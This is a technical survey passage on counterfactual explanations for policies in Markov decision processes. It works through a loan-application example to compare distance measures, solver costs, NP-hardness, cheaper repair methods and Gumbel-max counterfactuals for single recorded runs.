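The same freedom would cause a serious error if the requirement were a minimum probability of reaching a good state, because the solver could assign a client who waits forever a probability of 1 of reaching it. Swapping the target and reversing the inequality is therefore not enough to require "granted with probability at least 0.8". In the actual loan model, every run ends in Granted or Rejected, so the analyst can limit the probability of rejection to 0.2 instead. The two requirements differ when runs can go on forever, as with the robot that avoids collisions by never moving.

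If no policy meets the limit, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. For each model, Kobialka and colleagues tested eleven limits, from 0.0001 to 1, with each of ten randomly generated starting policies. Of the 110 problems for GrepS, a model of how customers use a service that tests programming skills, 20 were infeasible, and the solver found an optimal solution for the other 90. Whether a limit is achievable does not depend on the starting policy, so the 20 infeasible problems must be those with the two strictest limits, 0.0001 and 0.1.

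### The loan example by hand

The loan model is small enough to solve without a solver. Let q be the probability that the client quits at Rework. A client who reaches Rework is rejected with probability q + 0.2 · (1 − q), and the bank sends half of all direct applications there. If nothing else changes, the requirement is

0.95 × (0.1 + 0.4q) + 0.05 ≤ 0.2,

which gives q ≤ 0.055 / 0.38 = 0.1447. The client has to quit about 14 times in 100 instead of 70, and submit the rework in the other 86 cases. The change at Rework is 0.7 − 0.1447 = 0.5553.

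No other single decision is enough:

- Going to a consultation first makes matters worse, because this client always quits after one.
- Asking for a consultation after every mistake changes nothing, for the same reason.
- Always applying after a consultation helps too little, because this client rarely gets to one.

Any other solution must therefore change at least two states. With equal weights, each additional state adds 1 to the total distance, so changing more states helps only if it lowers the sum of d₁ and d∞ by more than 1. That is impossible in this model because the sum is only 0.617 for the change at Rework. Submitting more reworks is therefore the counterfactual strategy. Kobialka and colleagues find the same strategy and round the probabilities to 0.14 and 0.86.

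Rounding q down to 0.14 gives a probability of rejection of 0.198, but rounding it up to 0.15 gives 0.202, which makes the explanation invalid. The closest policy in this example is exactly at the limit, so it also leaves no margin for errors in the model.

The table compares this result with four other policies that also meet the limit.

| Policy | What changes | Probability of rejection | d₀ | d₁ | d∞ | Sum |
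|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmit more often | Quit at Rework: 0.7 → 0.1447 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.555 | 1.617 |
| Always resubmit | Quit at Rework: 0.7 → 0 | 0.145 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.700 | 1.778 |
| Spread the change | Quit at Rework: 0.7 → 0.19; at Error: 0.8 → 0.29; at Consultation: 1 → 0.49 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.509 | 3.679 |
| Take advice first | Consult at the start: 0 → 0.89; quit at Consultation: 1 → 0.11 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.198 | 0.892 | 3.091 |
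| Best possible | Consult at the start: 0 → 1; quit at Consultation: 1 → 0; quit at Rework: 0.7 → 0 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 4.300 |

The best possible policy is the furthest from the client's habits by every measure except d₀, where it ties with the spread-out one.

If the client cannot change what they do at Rework, perhaps because they never have time for a second round of forms, the answer becomes to take advice first. An analyst can add this constraint by fixing σ′(Rework, a) = σ(Rework, a) for both actions. DiCE, the method in Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), lets users do the same for classifiers by naming the features that may change or setting a range, such as an income of no more than 200,000. With Rework fixed, no single change is enough. Under the closest policy, the client asks for a consultation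 first in about 89 per cent of cases and, after a consultation, applies about 89 per cent of the time. This policy is almost twice as far from the client's present habits.

### How the distance decides the explanation

All the policies in the table are valid, so which of them counts as the explanation depends on the distance alone.

If only the number of changed states matters, all policies in which the client quits at Rework with probability 0.1447 or less are equally close, and the solver may return any of them. One is "always resubmit", which is easier to remember and follow than "resubmit 86 times in 100". It also leaves some margin, with a rejection probability of 0.145.

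If only the average change matters, the answer is the 0.1447 policy. Each unit of probability the client moves at Rework lowers the risk of rejection by 0.38. A unit moved after a mistake lowers it by at most 0.05, because only one client in twenty makes a mistake. Going for advice first does not help until the client moves more than 0.6 of the probability at Consultation, which is already more than the 0.5553 needed at Rework.

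Under d∞, only the largest change matters, so the optimum spreads the change over three decisions. Each moves by 0.5094, slightly less than the 0.5553 needed when only Rework changes. Few people would accept this as an explanation, because the client would have to change two more habits by about half, both of which matter only after a mistake, to make the change at Rework smaller by 0.046.

When the number of states has no weight, the spread-out policy beats the first policy in the table only if d∞ has at least about 2.4 times the weight of d₁. The factor rises to about 5.3 if the average covers only the four states with a choice instead of all nine. The choice of which states to average over can therefore determine which explanation the client gets.

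None of the three distances depends on how often a decision arises. The impatient client faces the decision at Rework in 47.5 per cent of runs and the one at Consultation in 1 per cent, yet a change of 0.5 counts the same in both. One remedy is to multiply each Δ(s) by the share of runs in which the original policy reaches s. These shares are fixed numbers, so the constraints keep their form. But changes in states that the original policy never reaches would then add nothing to the distance, and the result could contain any number of them.

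The influence of the distance was already clear in work on games without chance. Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, study a player who loses with a deterministic strategy, and they look for the states that caused the loss. A set of states is a cause if the player would have won with every closest strategy that avoids it. They compare three distances:

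- the number of states in which the two strategies decide differently, which is d₀ for deterministic policies;
- the largest number of changed decisions that can come up in a single play;
- how soon the plays of the two strategies can diverge, where a later divergence means a smaller distance.

In one of their games, a single state is the cause under the first of these distances. Under the other two, that state alone is not enough, and the cause must be a set of two states. A distance based on the time of divergence favours late corrections. This may suit someone who wants to know the last point at which they could have changed the outcome, but not someone who wants to know where things started to go wrong.

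Changes can also be counted along a single run instead of over a whole policy. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) minimizes the number of actions changed on one observed path. If the path visits a state twice and the agent should have acted differently both times, this count gives two changes, while d₀ gives one.

### A penalty instead of a limit

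COUNTERPOL, the method that works with a target level of performance, shows what the strict constraints contribute. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, start from a trained network π₀ and a target R for its expected total reward J. They minimise

|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀, π),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between action probabilities, and k sets how much closeness counts. The algorithm runs as follows:

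1. Let the current policy play a number of episodes and estimate J from them.
2. Stop if the estimate is close enough to R.
3. Otherwise adjust the network's weights by a small step that lowers the sum.
4. After every m steps, replace π₀ in the penalty with the current policy.

Deshmukh and colleagues added the last step because the penalty otherwise keeps the policy near the original and can prevent it from reaching the target. The replacement solves this problem but weakens the claim that the change is minimal, since after the first replacement the penalty measures the distance to an intermediate policy instead of the original. Validity is also weaker because it is judged by an average over sampled episodes.

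COUNTERPOL can run the environment without knowing its transition probabilities, and it adjusts the network itself instead of a table of probabilities. Deshmukh and colleagues applied it to five standard test environments. They also used it to find the smallest change that makes a policy worse, so that developers know what to avoid. *BXRL* proposes replacing the reward with a measure of a chosen behaviour, so that one could ask for the smallest change that makes an agent show that behaviour to a given degree. The weight k still needs tuning for each application.

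The two approaches would also give different distances for the loan client. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in this form is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. "Always resubmit" would therefore be infinitely far from the impatient client's habits, whereas under total variation the change at Rework is 0.7. However, COUNTERPOL gives frequent decisions more weight, because it averages the divergence over the states in the sampled episodes. None of the distances by Kobialka and colleagues does this.

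### Any policy within a given distance

Sometimes a valid policy that is close to σ is enough, even without proof that it is the closest. Kobialka and colleagues call a policy an ε-counterfactual strategy if it keeps to the limit γ and its distance from σ is at most ε. Finding one takes less computation than minimising the distance, because the solver can stop at the first policy that satisfies the constraints.

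This version determines whether the goal can be reached within an acceptable amount of change. Suppose the impatient client asks whether they could have met the limit without changing any habit by more than 0.5. Under d∞ with ε = 0.5, no such policy exists, because the smallest possible maximum change is 0.5094. If the client is willing to change only one habit, but by any amount, the question uses d₀ with ε = 1, and the answer is yes.

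The disadvantage is that the solver may include pointless changes. Under d∞ with ε = 0.6, it could return a policy that quits at Rework with probability 0.1, at Error with 0.2 and at Consultation with 0.4, and also starts by asking for a consultation with probability 0.1. This policy qualifies because its probability of rejection is 0.185, but without the initial consultation that probability would be 0.160. The definition rules out only large changes, and a client who received this policy as an explanation would mistake the harmful consultation for advice. Repeating the search with smaller values of ε removes much of the room for such changes and approaches the minimum distance.

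### More than one answer

A client who cannot follow the closest policy needs an alternative. Kobialka and colleagues therefore compute several counterfactual strategies one after another, and reward each new one for differing from those before it. They take the measure of diversity from DiCE. For strategies σ₁ to σₙ, it is the determinant of a matrix K with the entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + the sum of Δ(s) over all states, for σᵢ and σⱼ).

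Each entry of the matrix measures how similar two strategies are. It is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two strategies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0 if they are the same and close to 1 if they have little in common. With more strategies, the determinant is still 0 if any two are identical and close to 0 if any two are nearly identical, however different the others are. Kobialka and colleagues add a small number to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the determinant well defined. The more recent *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the same construction for classifiers and sets this number to 10⁻⁶.

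The new objective is r₀·d₀ + r₁·d₁ + r∞·d∞ − λ · det(K), with λ = 2 in the experiments. The limit γ remains a constraint, so every strategy in the set is valid. But only the one computed without the diversity term is guaranteed to meet the definition of a counterfactual strategy, because that term can move the others farther from the original strategy to make the set more diverse.

The loan client shows how this trade works. Suppose the first strategy is to resubmit more often, with q = 0.1447, and the matrix compares only the new strategies with each other. These are the main candidates for second place:

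| Second strategy | Distance from the client's habits | Diversity | Objective with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first one again | 1.617 | 0 | 1.617 |
| Always resubmit | 1.778 | 0.237 | 1.304 |
| Take advice first | 3.091 | 0.910 | 1.270 |

The strategy of taking advice first ranks highest by a tiny margin. It is a real alternative, which a client who dislikes rework can follow. With λ = 1.9, however, "always resubmit" would rank highest, and the client would receive two versions of the same advice. An analyst should therefore try several values of λ before concluding that there is no other way to reach the goal.

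DiCE involves a similar trade-off between diversity and closeness to the original inputs. Mothilal and colleagues compute the whole set of alternatives at once by gradually adjusting the inputs for up to 5,000 steps. On four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of their counterfactuals were valid, even when they asked for ten at a time. The continuous features varied up to eleven times as much as with the simpler methods they tested for comparison, but the counterfactuals were further from the original inputs.

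DiCE encourages validity by penalising results in the wrong class, but does not guarantee it. For sparsity, it leaves the number of changed features out of the optimisation because the count is not convex, and afterwards resets small changes one by one for as long as the class stays the same. Kobialka and colleagues' method for policies can include both validity and sparsity directly in the optimisation because its solver accepts strict constraints and 0/1 variables.

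They tested the diversity method on GrepS and on two models learned from a bank's logs of loan applications, with 64 to 158 states, and computed three strategies for each problem. The strategies differed only slightly in their distance from the starting policy. They measured a strategy's novelty as the share of the actions whose probability it changed that no earlier strategy had changed. Each strategy contained new changes, and the range was widest for intermediate limits.

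Both the novelty and the distance from the starting policy grew as the limit became looser, until the starting policy met the limit. The smallest possible distance cannot grow as the limit rises, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The growth in distance therefore most likely comes from the diversity term, since a looser limit lets the solver choose strategies that differ more from each other.

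The novelty score can also count a change as new when it doesn't provide a new way to reach the goal. Suppose a second strategy for the loan client keeps the improvement at Rework and also asks for a consultation after every mistake, but still quits after every consultation. The score would count the change at Error as new, although it has no effect on the probability of rejection. To find such changes, an analyst can adapt the last step of DiCE by restoring the original probabilities in one state at a time and recomputing the probability of reaching t. If that probability stays within the limit, the change in that state does not belong in the explanation.

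## How hard the computation is, and cheaper methods

The loan client has only four decisions to make, so one can find the closest policy by hand. Larger models need a solver. Kobialka and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and gave it one processor core, 2.5 GB of memory and at most 30 minutes per problem.

### Running times

On GrepS and the two models from bank logs, the solver took an average of 0.01, 0.79 and 1.00 seconds, and never more than about five. These models have at most 158 states. The fourth dataset, 10,000 Spotify listening sessions, produced models with up to 15,000 states. In these models the agent is a listener, and the outcome to avoid is a session with fewer than 15 songs.

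Kobialka and colleagues built ten Spotify models from a random tenth of the sessions each, ten from a fifth, and so on up to the full dataset. With ten random starting policies and eleven limits per model, this makes 1,100 problems for each size. For limits of 0.4 and above, the solver always finished within 14 seconds. But Kobialka and colleagues call these problems trivial: the starting policy already meets the limit, so nothing has to change. The limits of 0.2 and 0.3 were the hard ones, with 200 problems for each size:

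| Share of sessions | Average number of states | Closest policy found | Valid policy found, but not proved closest | Proved infeasible | Out of time | Mean time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,703 | 10 | 0 | 188 | 2 | 266 |
| 20% | 7,972 | 7 | 9 | 143 | 41 | 978 |
| 30% | 9,379 | 3 | 17 | 120 | 60 | 1,352 |
| 40% | 10,603 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 194 | 1,793 |
| 50% to 100% | 11,581 to 14,860 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 at each size | 1,800 |

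Kobialka and colleagues conclude that their method is efficient for models with up to 10,000 states and 20,000 transitions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 11,000 Spotify problems, 7,000 were trivial, the solver proved 1,950 infeasible, and it ran out of time on 2,004. The remaining 46 produced a changed policy, and the solver proved only 20 of these to be the closest possible. However, the claim is well supported for models with a few hundred states.

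Much of the solver's work was also unnecessary. At the smallest size, 190 of the 200 problems in the table had no solution. (This count includes the two that ran out of time, which must be infeasible because feasibility does not depend on the starting policy.) A model checker such as Storm can compute the lowest achievable probability directly, usually within seconds for models of this size, and any limit below it is infeasible. An analyst should therefore compute this probability first and call the solver only if the limit is feasible.

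The eleven limits were poorly suited to these models. In nine of the ten smallest models, no policy gets the probability down to 0.3, but every starting policy already meets the limit of 0.4. Only a limit between these two values would require a real change, and the experiment included none. A better test would have set each model's limits between the lowest achievable probability and that of the starting policy.

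Kobialka and colleagues also generated the starting policies at random instead of training them by reinforcement learning. A random policy usually mixes all the available actions in every state, whereas a trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one action. Trained policies like this could make the search easier or harder, and the experiment provides no evidence either way.

### Non-convexity and hardness

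Kobialka and colleagues prove that their optimisation problem is non-convex and state that this rules out polynomial-time algorithms (those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size). To prove non-convexity, they write the products in the Bellman equation for the start of the loan procedure as a matrix and show that it has a negative eigenvalue, −1.

The proof only shows that this way of writing the problem is non-convex. The same equation appears when one looks for the policy with the lowest probability of rejection, with the action probabilities as unknowns. That problem is easy because it can be rewritten as a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Whether the closest policy is hard to find depends on which distance measure is used.

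Suppose only d∞ matters, the largest change in any state, and fix a bound b on it. The new policy may then move up to b of the probability in every state, and a change in one state does not use up the allowance in another. The permitted mixtures of actions in each state therefore act like the actions of a new MDP. To find the lowest probability of reaching t in it, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and let x(s) be the sum of these numbers over all actions. The task is to minimise the expected number of arrivals in t, subject to two constraints:

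- **Flow.** x(s) equals the expected number of arrivals in s from other steps, plus 1 if s is the initial state.
- **Change.** ½ · Σₐ |x(s, a) − σ(s, a) · x(s)| ≤ b · x(s) in every state.

Because b is a fixed number, this becomes a linear program once each absolute value is split into a pair of inequalities. The new policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/x(s), and keeps the old probabilities in states that it never reaches. Before solving the program, one has to find the states from which a permitted policy can avoid t with certainty, and treat them as end states. Otherwise an agent that stays in them forever would make the expected numbers infinite.

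A larger b can only lower the achievable probability, so bisection finds the smallest b that meets the limit. For the impatient loan client and the limit of 0.2:

| Largest permitted change b | Lowest probability of rejection | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.204 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.110 | Yes |
| 0.625 | 0.148 | Yes |
| 0.5625 | 0.176 | Yes |

Further steps converge to 0.5094, which rounds to the 0.51 below which Kobialka and colleagues state that no valid policy exists. Twenty halvings determine b to within a millionth, so for d∞ the problem takes polynomial time at any fixed accuracy.

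The policy that bisection returns is usually a poor explanation, because it spreads changes over many states, but b gives a lower bound on the full distance. Any valid policy for the loan client changes at least one state, has a largest change of at least 0.5094, and has an average change of at least 0.5094/9. The sum d₀ + d₁ + d∞ is therefore at least 1.566. The policy of submitting more reworks has a distance of 1.617, so this quick calculation proves that it is within about 3 per cent of the minimum. The bound is much weaker for models in which many states have to change.

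Minimizing either of the other two distances is computationally hard. Suppose a bank picks one of m requirements at random, and the client can satisfy each one with either of two documents. The client currently quits whenever a requirement comes up and would also quit rather than obtain any document. The limit is 0, so the client must never be rejected. The client then has to change the decision for all m requirements and for every document they use. For example, if the three requirements accept A or B, B or C, and A or C, two documents are enough, and the client has to change five decisions.

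In general, the smallest number of changes is m plus the smallest number of documents that together satisfy all the requirements. Finding the smallest number of documents is the vertex cover problem, whose yes-or-no version (do k documents suffice?) is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Each change in the example reverses a decision completely, so d₁ is proportional to the number of changes and just as hard to minimise. The weighted sum is hard to minimise for the same reason. Only d∞ is easy to minimise, because it is 1 whichever documents the client picks.

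Unless P = NP, the conclusion by Kobialka and colleagues is therefore correct for their distance, although non-convexity does not prove it. The example also shows that finding an ε-counterfactual strategy under d₀ or d₁ is just as hard in the worst case.

### Minimal changes in two-player games

Researchers had already proved similar results for games in which an opponent takes the place of chance. A strategy wins such a game only if it succeeds against everything the opponent can do. Parreaux and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k decisions can turn a losing strategy into a winning one. The version that limits how many changed decisions can come up in a single play also has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

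Checking that a given strategy wins and counting its changes both take polynomial time. Checking whether a set of states caused the loss also takes polynomial time for some distances, although one of these results covers only games without cycles. Checking that no winning strategy needs fewer changes is coNP-complete. A second program can therefore quickly confirm that a strategy wins, but there is no known way to give it a short proof that the strategy is minimal.

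Anyone who receives a counterfactual strategy can confirm that it is valid by running a model checker once, but they can confirm that it is the closest only by repeating the search. Otherwise, they have to trust the solver.

Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2023), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, independently studied the same kind of task under the name "strategy repair" and also proved it NP-complete. They were more interested in fixing strategies than in explaining them. Their short follow-up, *Towards Strategy Repair for Adjustable Autonomy*, applies the idea to agents whose requirements change while they are running. A minimal repair then keeps as much of the already programmed behaviour as possible.

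Changing the game instead of the strategy can be just as hard. *Generalized Bidding Games* (2026) covers games in which the players may bid for the right to move. These games are equivalent to a class of games with chance. Deciding whether a limited number of changes to such a bidding game can bring a player's threshold below a given value is NP-complete.

### What cheaper methods give up

An analyst who cannot wait for an exact solution has several alternatives.

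| Method | Does the result meet the limit? | How close is it to the original policy? | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Proved | Proved closest, if the solver finishes | A model |
| Bisection | Proved | Smallest possible largest change, but often many changes | A model |
| Local optimisation | Provable by a final check | No small adjustment brings it closer | A model |
| Greedy repair | Provable by a final check | Often near the minimum, without a guarantee | A model |
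| Gradient search | Estimated from samples | Encouraged by a penalty | A simulator |
| Proposals from a language model | Provable by a final check | Not considered | A model and a description of the task |

Kobialka and colleagues suggest linearising the problem and optimising locally to save time. Given a current policy with action probability σ₀ and reachability probability p₀, one can replace each product σ′ · p in the Bellman equations with σ₀ · p + σ′ · p₀ − σ₀ · p₀. This expression is linear, and it is accurate as long as σ′ and p stay close to σ₀ and p₀. The algorithm solves the simplified problem for a small step, recomputes the true probabilities and repeats.

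Such a method can miss changes that help only in combination. Suppose the loan client never makes mistakes in the form and cannot change what they do at Rework, where they still quit seven times in ten. The probability of rejection is then 0.38. Asking for a consultation more often raises it, because this client quits after every consultation, and applying after a consultation has no effect, because this client never has one. Making both changes lowers the probability to 0.076, but no small step from the client's current behaviour leads there. One remedy is to run the search again from the best possible policy, which is quick to compute, and move back towards the original policy as long as the limit holds.

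**Greedy repair.** A greedy algorithm changes one decision at a time. Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues, in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation*, improve such an algorithm for two-player games. It works outwards from the positions where the current strategy already wins:

1. Find the positions from which the player could move straight into this winning region but currently does not.
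2. Change the decision in one of them. Every position from which the old strategy leads there now wins as well.
3. Repeat until the strategy wins from every position where winning is possible.

The hard part is choosing which position to change. Some choices are safe because every winning strategy must change the decision there. Calamoneri and colleagues merge positions that the same change would repair, which makes the game smaller and reveals more of these forced changes.

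On random games with 1,000 positions, the greedy and exact algorithms both needed about 238 changes on average, nearly all of them forced. On games built from dense vertex cover problems with 70 vertices, the greedy algorithm took 0.12 seconds, compared with 155 for the exact one, but made roughly 16 per cent more changes than necessary. Without the merging, it made about 35 per cent more. Good results on random games may therefore not carry over to harder ones.

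When the requirement is a limit on a probability, there is no winning region to extend, so a greedy method for MDPs would have to pick the change that lowers the probability most. Like local optimisation, it would get stuck on the client who never makes mistakes.

COUNTERPOL uses gradient search to adjust a network towards a target return, and it does not need a model. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on three simple control tasks, with three partly or fully trained policies per task and three targets per policy. In all 27 combinations, the average return ended within their chosen tolerance of the target. For a pole-balancing task, that tolerance was 10 points, on targets between 50 and 450.

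The search can take a lot of computation. Lowering the return of one pole-balancing policy from 368 to 250 took about 1,340 rounds on average. Each round had up to ten gradient steps of ten episodes each, for a total of up to about 134,000 episodes. Deshmukh and colleagues report the returns and the number of rounds but not how far the new policies were from the original ones, so it is unclear whether the changes were small.

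Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL does the same as trust-region methods, a standard family of training algorithms that limit how much the policy changes in each step. With that target, the "explanation" is just the policy that further training would produce. COUNTERPOL also outputs a second network instead of a list of changed decisions, so someone has to watch both policies to work out how they differ. In a simulated moon landing, for example, the researchers saw that under the improved policy the lander came down more evenly and landed slightly further to the left, between the flags.

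*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025) describes a later method for actions that are quantities instead of choices from a list. The method learns one counterfactual policy for many recorded episodes. It can also hold some decisions fixed, such as those in critical physiological states, by treating them as part of the environment. It was tested on diabetes control and moon landing.

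**Proposals from a language model.** A method for suggesting policy changes need not be reliable if a model checker tests them afterwards. *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) uses a language model to suggest changes and the model checker Storm to test them. After Storm checks the trained policy, a program extracts every state in which the chosen action can lead directly to a failure. The language model receives a description of the task and each of these mistakes, explains what went wrong and proposes another action. The program then rebuilds the Markov chain with the new actions, and Storm checks it again.

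Gross and Spieker used GPT-4 Turbo, which far stronger models have since replaced, and a cleaning robot that they had trained by reinforcement learning. They described the task to the language model either in plain English or as PRISM code. For comparison, they also replaced each mistake with the network's own second choice. The probabilities of failure were:

| Failure | Original policy | Proposals from plain English | Proposals from PRISM code | Network's second choice |
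|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

Two of the twelve attempted repairs made the policy worse, and only the second check revealed this. The wording of the task also mattered, since a description written specifically for the energy problem lowered the probability of running out of energy to 0.265. Storm checks only the actions, not the reasons given for them. Gross and Spieker read 44 of the explanations about energy and judged about three quarters of them sensible.

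The method corrects only the last decision before a failure, and it isn't designed to meet a particular limit or keep the number of changes small. For the impatient loan client, it would apply to the three states where quitting leads straight to rejection. If the language model proposed the other action in each, the probability of rejection would fall to 0.096. This is well within the limit of 0.2, but one change would be enough. Restoring the client's original behavior in one state at a time, as long as the limit still holds, leaves "always resubmit" as the only change.

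## Explaining one recorded run

A counterfactual strategy describes how clients with certain habits should act in general. A client whose application failed last Tuesday may only want to know whether it would have succeeded if they had acted differently that day. The model's ordinary probabilities aren't enough to answer this, because the failure is evidence about the client's luck that day.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes a forecast from a counterfactual in symbols. Let H be what happened before the decision, F what happened after it, and a′ the alternative action. A forecast is p(Y | H, a′), the distribution of outcomes Y after a′, given H. A counterfactual is p(Y under a′ | H, F), which also uses F to infer the hidden circumstances of that run. Looking up other runs in which someone took a′ gives only the forecast because, as *A Definition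 and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out, their hidden circumstances may have been different.

The two answers sometimes agree, as they do for a loan client who applied without advice, got the form back and quit. Quitting always leads to rejection, so the rejection is no evidence of how the bank would have treated a resubmitted form, and both answers are 0.8.

In an example where luck matters, the bank offers two forms. It grants the loan for 50 per cent of short forms (action a) and 80 per cent of long ones (action b). A client sent the short form, and the bank refused the loan. How likely is it that the long form would have succeeded this time?

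### Hidden noise

Structural causal models answer such questions by separating chance from everything else. The next state is a fixed function of the state, the action and a hidden noise value:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

The noise uₜ is a new random draw at each step. Once its value is known, nothing random remains. *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) lists three steps for computing a counterfactual: infer the noise from the record, replace the action, and apply g again with the same noise.

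In one example, a robot's next position is its old position plus its movement plus noise. The robot started at (0, 0), tried to move by (0, 1) and arrived at (0.1, 0.5), so the noise was (0.1, −0.5). If it had tried to move by (0, 0.5) with the same noise, it would have arrived at (0.1, 0). The counterfactual is certain here because the record determines the noise exactly.

In an MDP, many noise values lead to the same next state, so the record only narrows them down. For the two forms, there are four kinds of noise, depending on which forms would succeed. Let q be the probability that only the short one would:

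| Forms that would succeed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 − q |
| Only the short form | q |
| Only the long form | 0.3 + q |
| Neither | 0.2 − q |

For every q from 0 to 0.2, the short form succeeds with probability 0.5 and the long form with probability 0.8, as in the MDP. The refusal rules out the first two rows. The probability that the long form would have succeeded is therefore (0.3 + q)/0.5 = 0.6 + 2q, which ranges from 0.6 to 1. If the results of the two forms were independent, q would be 0.1 and this probability would be 0.8, the same as the forecast.

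More data cannot determine q, because nobody can send both forms under the same luck and compare the results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example of two causal models that fit the same MDP but predict different outcomes for the same question, each with certainty.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

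Oberst and Sontag therefore add an assumption, counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred, and a different action would have changed the probabilities of outcomes i and j from pᵢ and pⱼ to pᵢ′ and pⱼ′. Under this assumption, j could have occurred instead of i only if pⱼ′/pⱼ > pᵢ′/pᵢ, meaning that the different action would have made j more likely relative to i.

Switching from the short form to the long one multiplies the probability of a grant by 1.6 and the probability of a refusal by 0.4. Stability therefore implies that anyone who gets the loan with the short form would also get it with the long one, so q = 0 and the answer is 0.6.

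This is plausible if the long form just gives the bank more of the same useful information. It is wrong if the long form hurts some clients, for example by revealing a debt that the short form does not ask about. Someone who knows the bank would have to judge whether such clients exist, because the log cannot show this.

With three or more outcomes, stability may leave a range of answers. Oberst and Sontag get a single number by choosing a specific mechanism, the Gumbel-max model. Each possible next state s receives a score,

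log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Gₛ,

and the state with the highest score occurs. The Gₛ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate as −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1. With this distribution, each state wins exactly as often as the MDP requires.

To compute a counterfactual, a program draws many sets of noise values, discards those that don't reproduce the recorded step, and applies the rest to the alternative action. The outcome for either form depends only on D, the noise for "granted" minus the noise for "refused". The short form succeeds if D > 0, and the long form succeeds if D > log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. D is below 0 in 50 per cent of draws and below −1.39 in 20 per cent, so the long form succeeds in (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 60 per cent of the cases in which the short form fails.

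### The best alternative with at most k changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues use this model to search for a better sequence of actions. They start from a recorded run of T steps and an MDP with a reward for each state and action. For each step t, they compute transition probabilities Pₜ, adjusted for what the record reveals about the noise at that step. They estimate these probabilities from 1,000 noise samples. In the adjusted model, repeating the recorded actions reproduces the recorded run with certainty.

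The search works backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes still allowed. If â is the recorded action at that point, h(s, r, c) is the larger of two values:

- **Keep the action:** R(s, â) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, â) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- **Change it:** the maximum, over all actions a other than â, of R(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

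If c is 0, the only option is to keep the action. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove by induction that the resulting policy has the highest expected reward among all policies that never change more than k actions. For n states and m actions, the running time is proportional to n²mTk. The problem is easier than finding a counterfactual strategy with the fewest changed states because it counts changes along one run and lets the alternative treat the same state differently at different times. To find the smallest sufficient change, one can raise k until the expected reward is high enough.

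The guarantee applies to an average over the noise that the record leaves open, so a particular alternative run may still be no better than the recorded one. The count of changes can also mislead, because it compares actions step by step. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* notes that repeating a recorded action may make no sense once the alternative run is in a different state. In the loan model, the client who applied, got the form back and quit could have gone for advice first and then applied. The client makes two new decisions, but the count is three because the bank's move now comes one step later, at the step where the client quit in the recorded run.

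Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the method on records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. Each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from eleven. With up to three sessions changed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients.

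For one patient, the improvement was 9.5 per cent. The algorithm mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the depression began to worsen again. A clinical psychologist from the original trial considered this sensible, since restructuring thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe.

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude from the modest gains that the therapists' choices were almost optimal. But gains would also look small if the themes had little effect on severity, or if the data were too sparse to show an effect. At most 1,460 sessions are spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, an average of fewer than 27 each, and the method treats the probabilities estimated from them as exact. If therapists chose themes because of something that the severity score leaves out, the model may also include effects that the themes did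 not have.

### Alternatives that drift away from the record

*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* proves that in the Gumbel-max model, the recorded step has no effect on the adjusted probabilities if no state can follow both it and the alternative step. The adjusted probabilities are then identical to those of the MDP, so an answer that looks like a counterfactual about this run is only a forecast.

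This happens to the loan client as soon as they seek advice first. In each of the first three steps, the possible next states in the alternative run differ from those in the recorded run. The bank then grants the application with probability 0.9, as it would for anyone who had taken advice.

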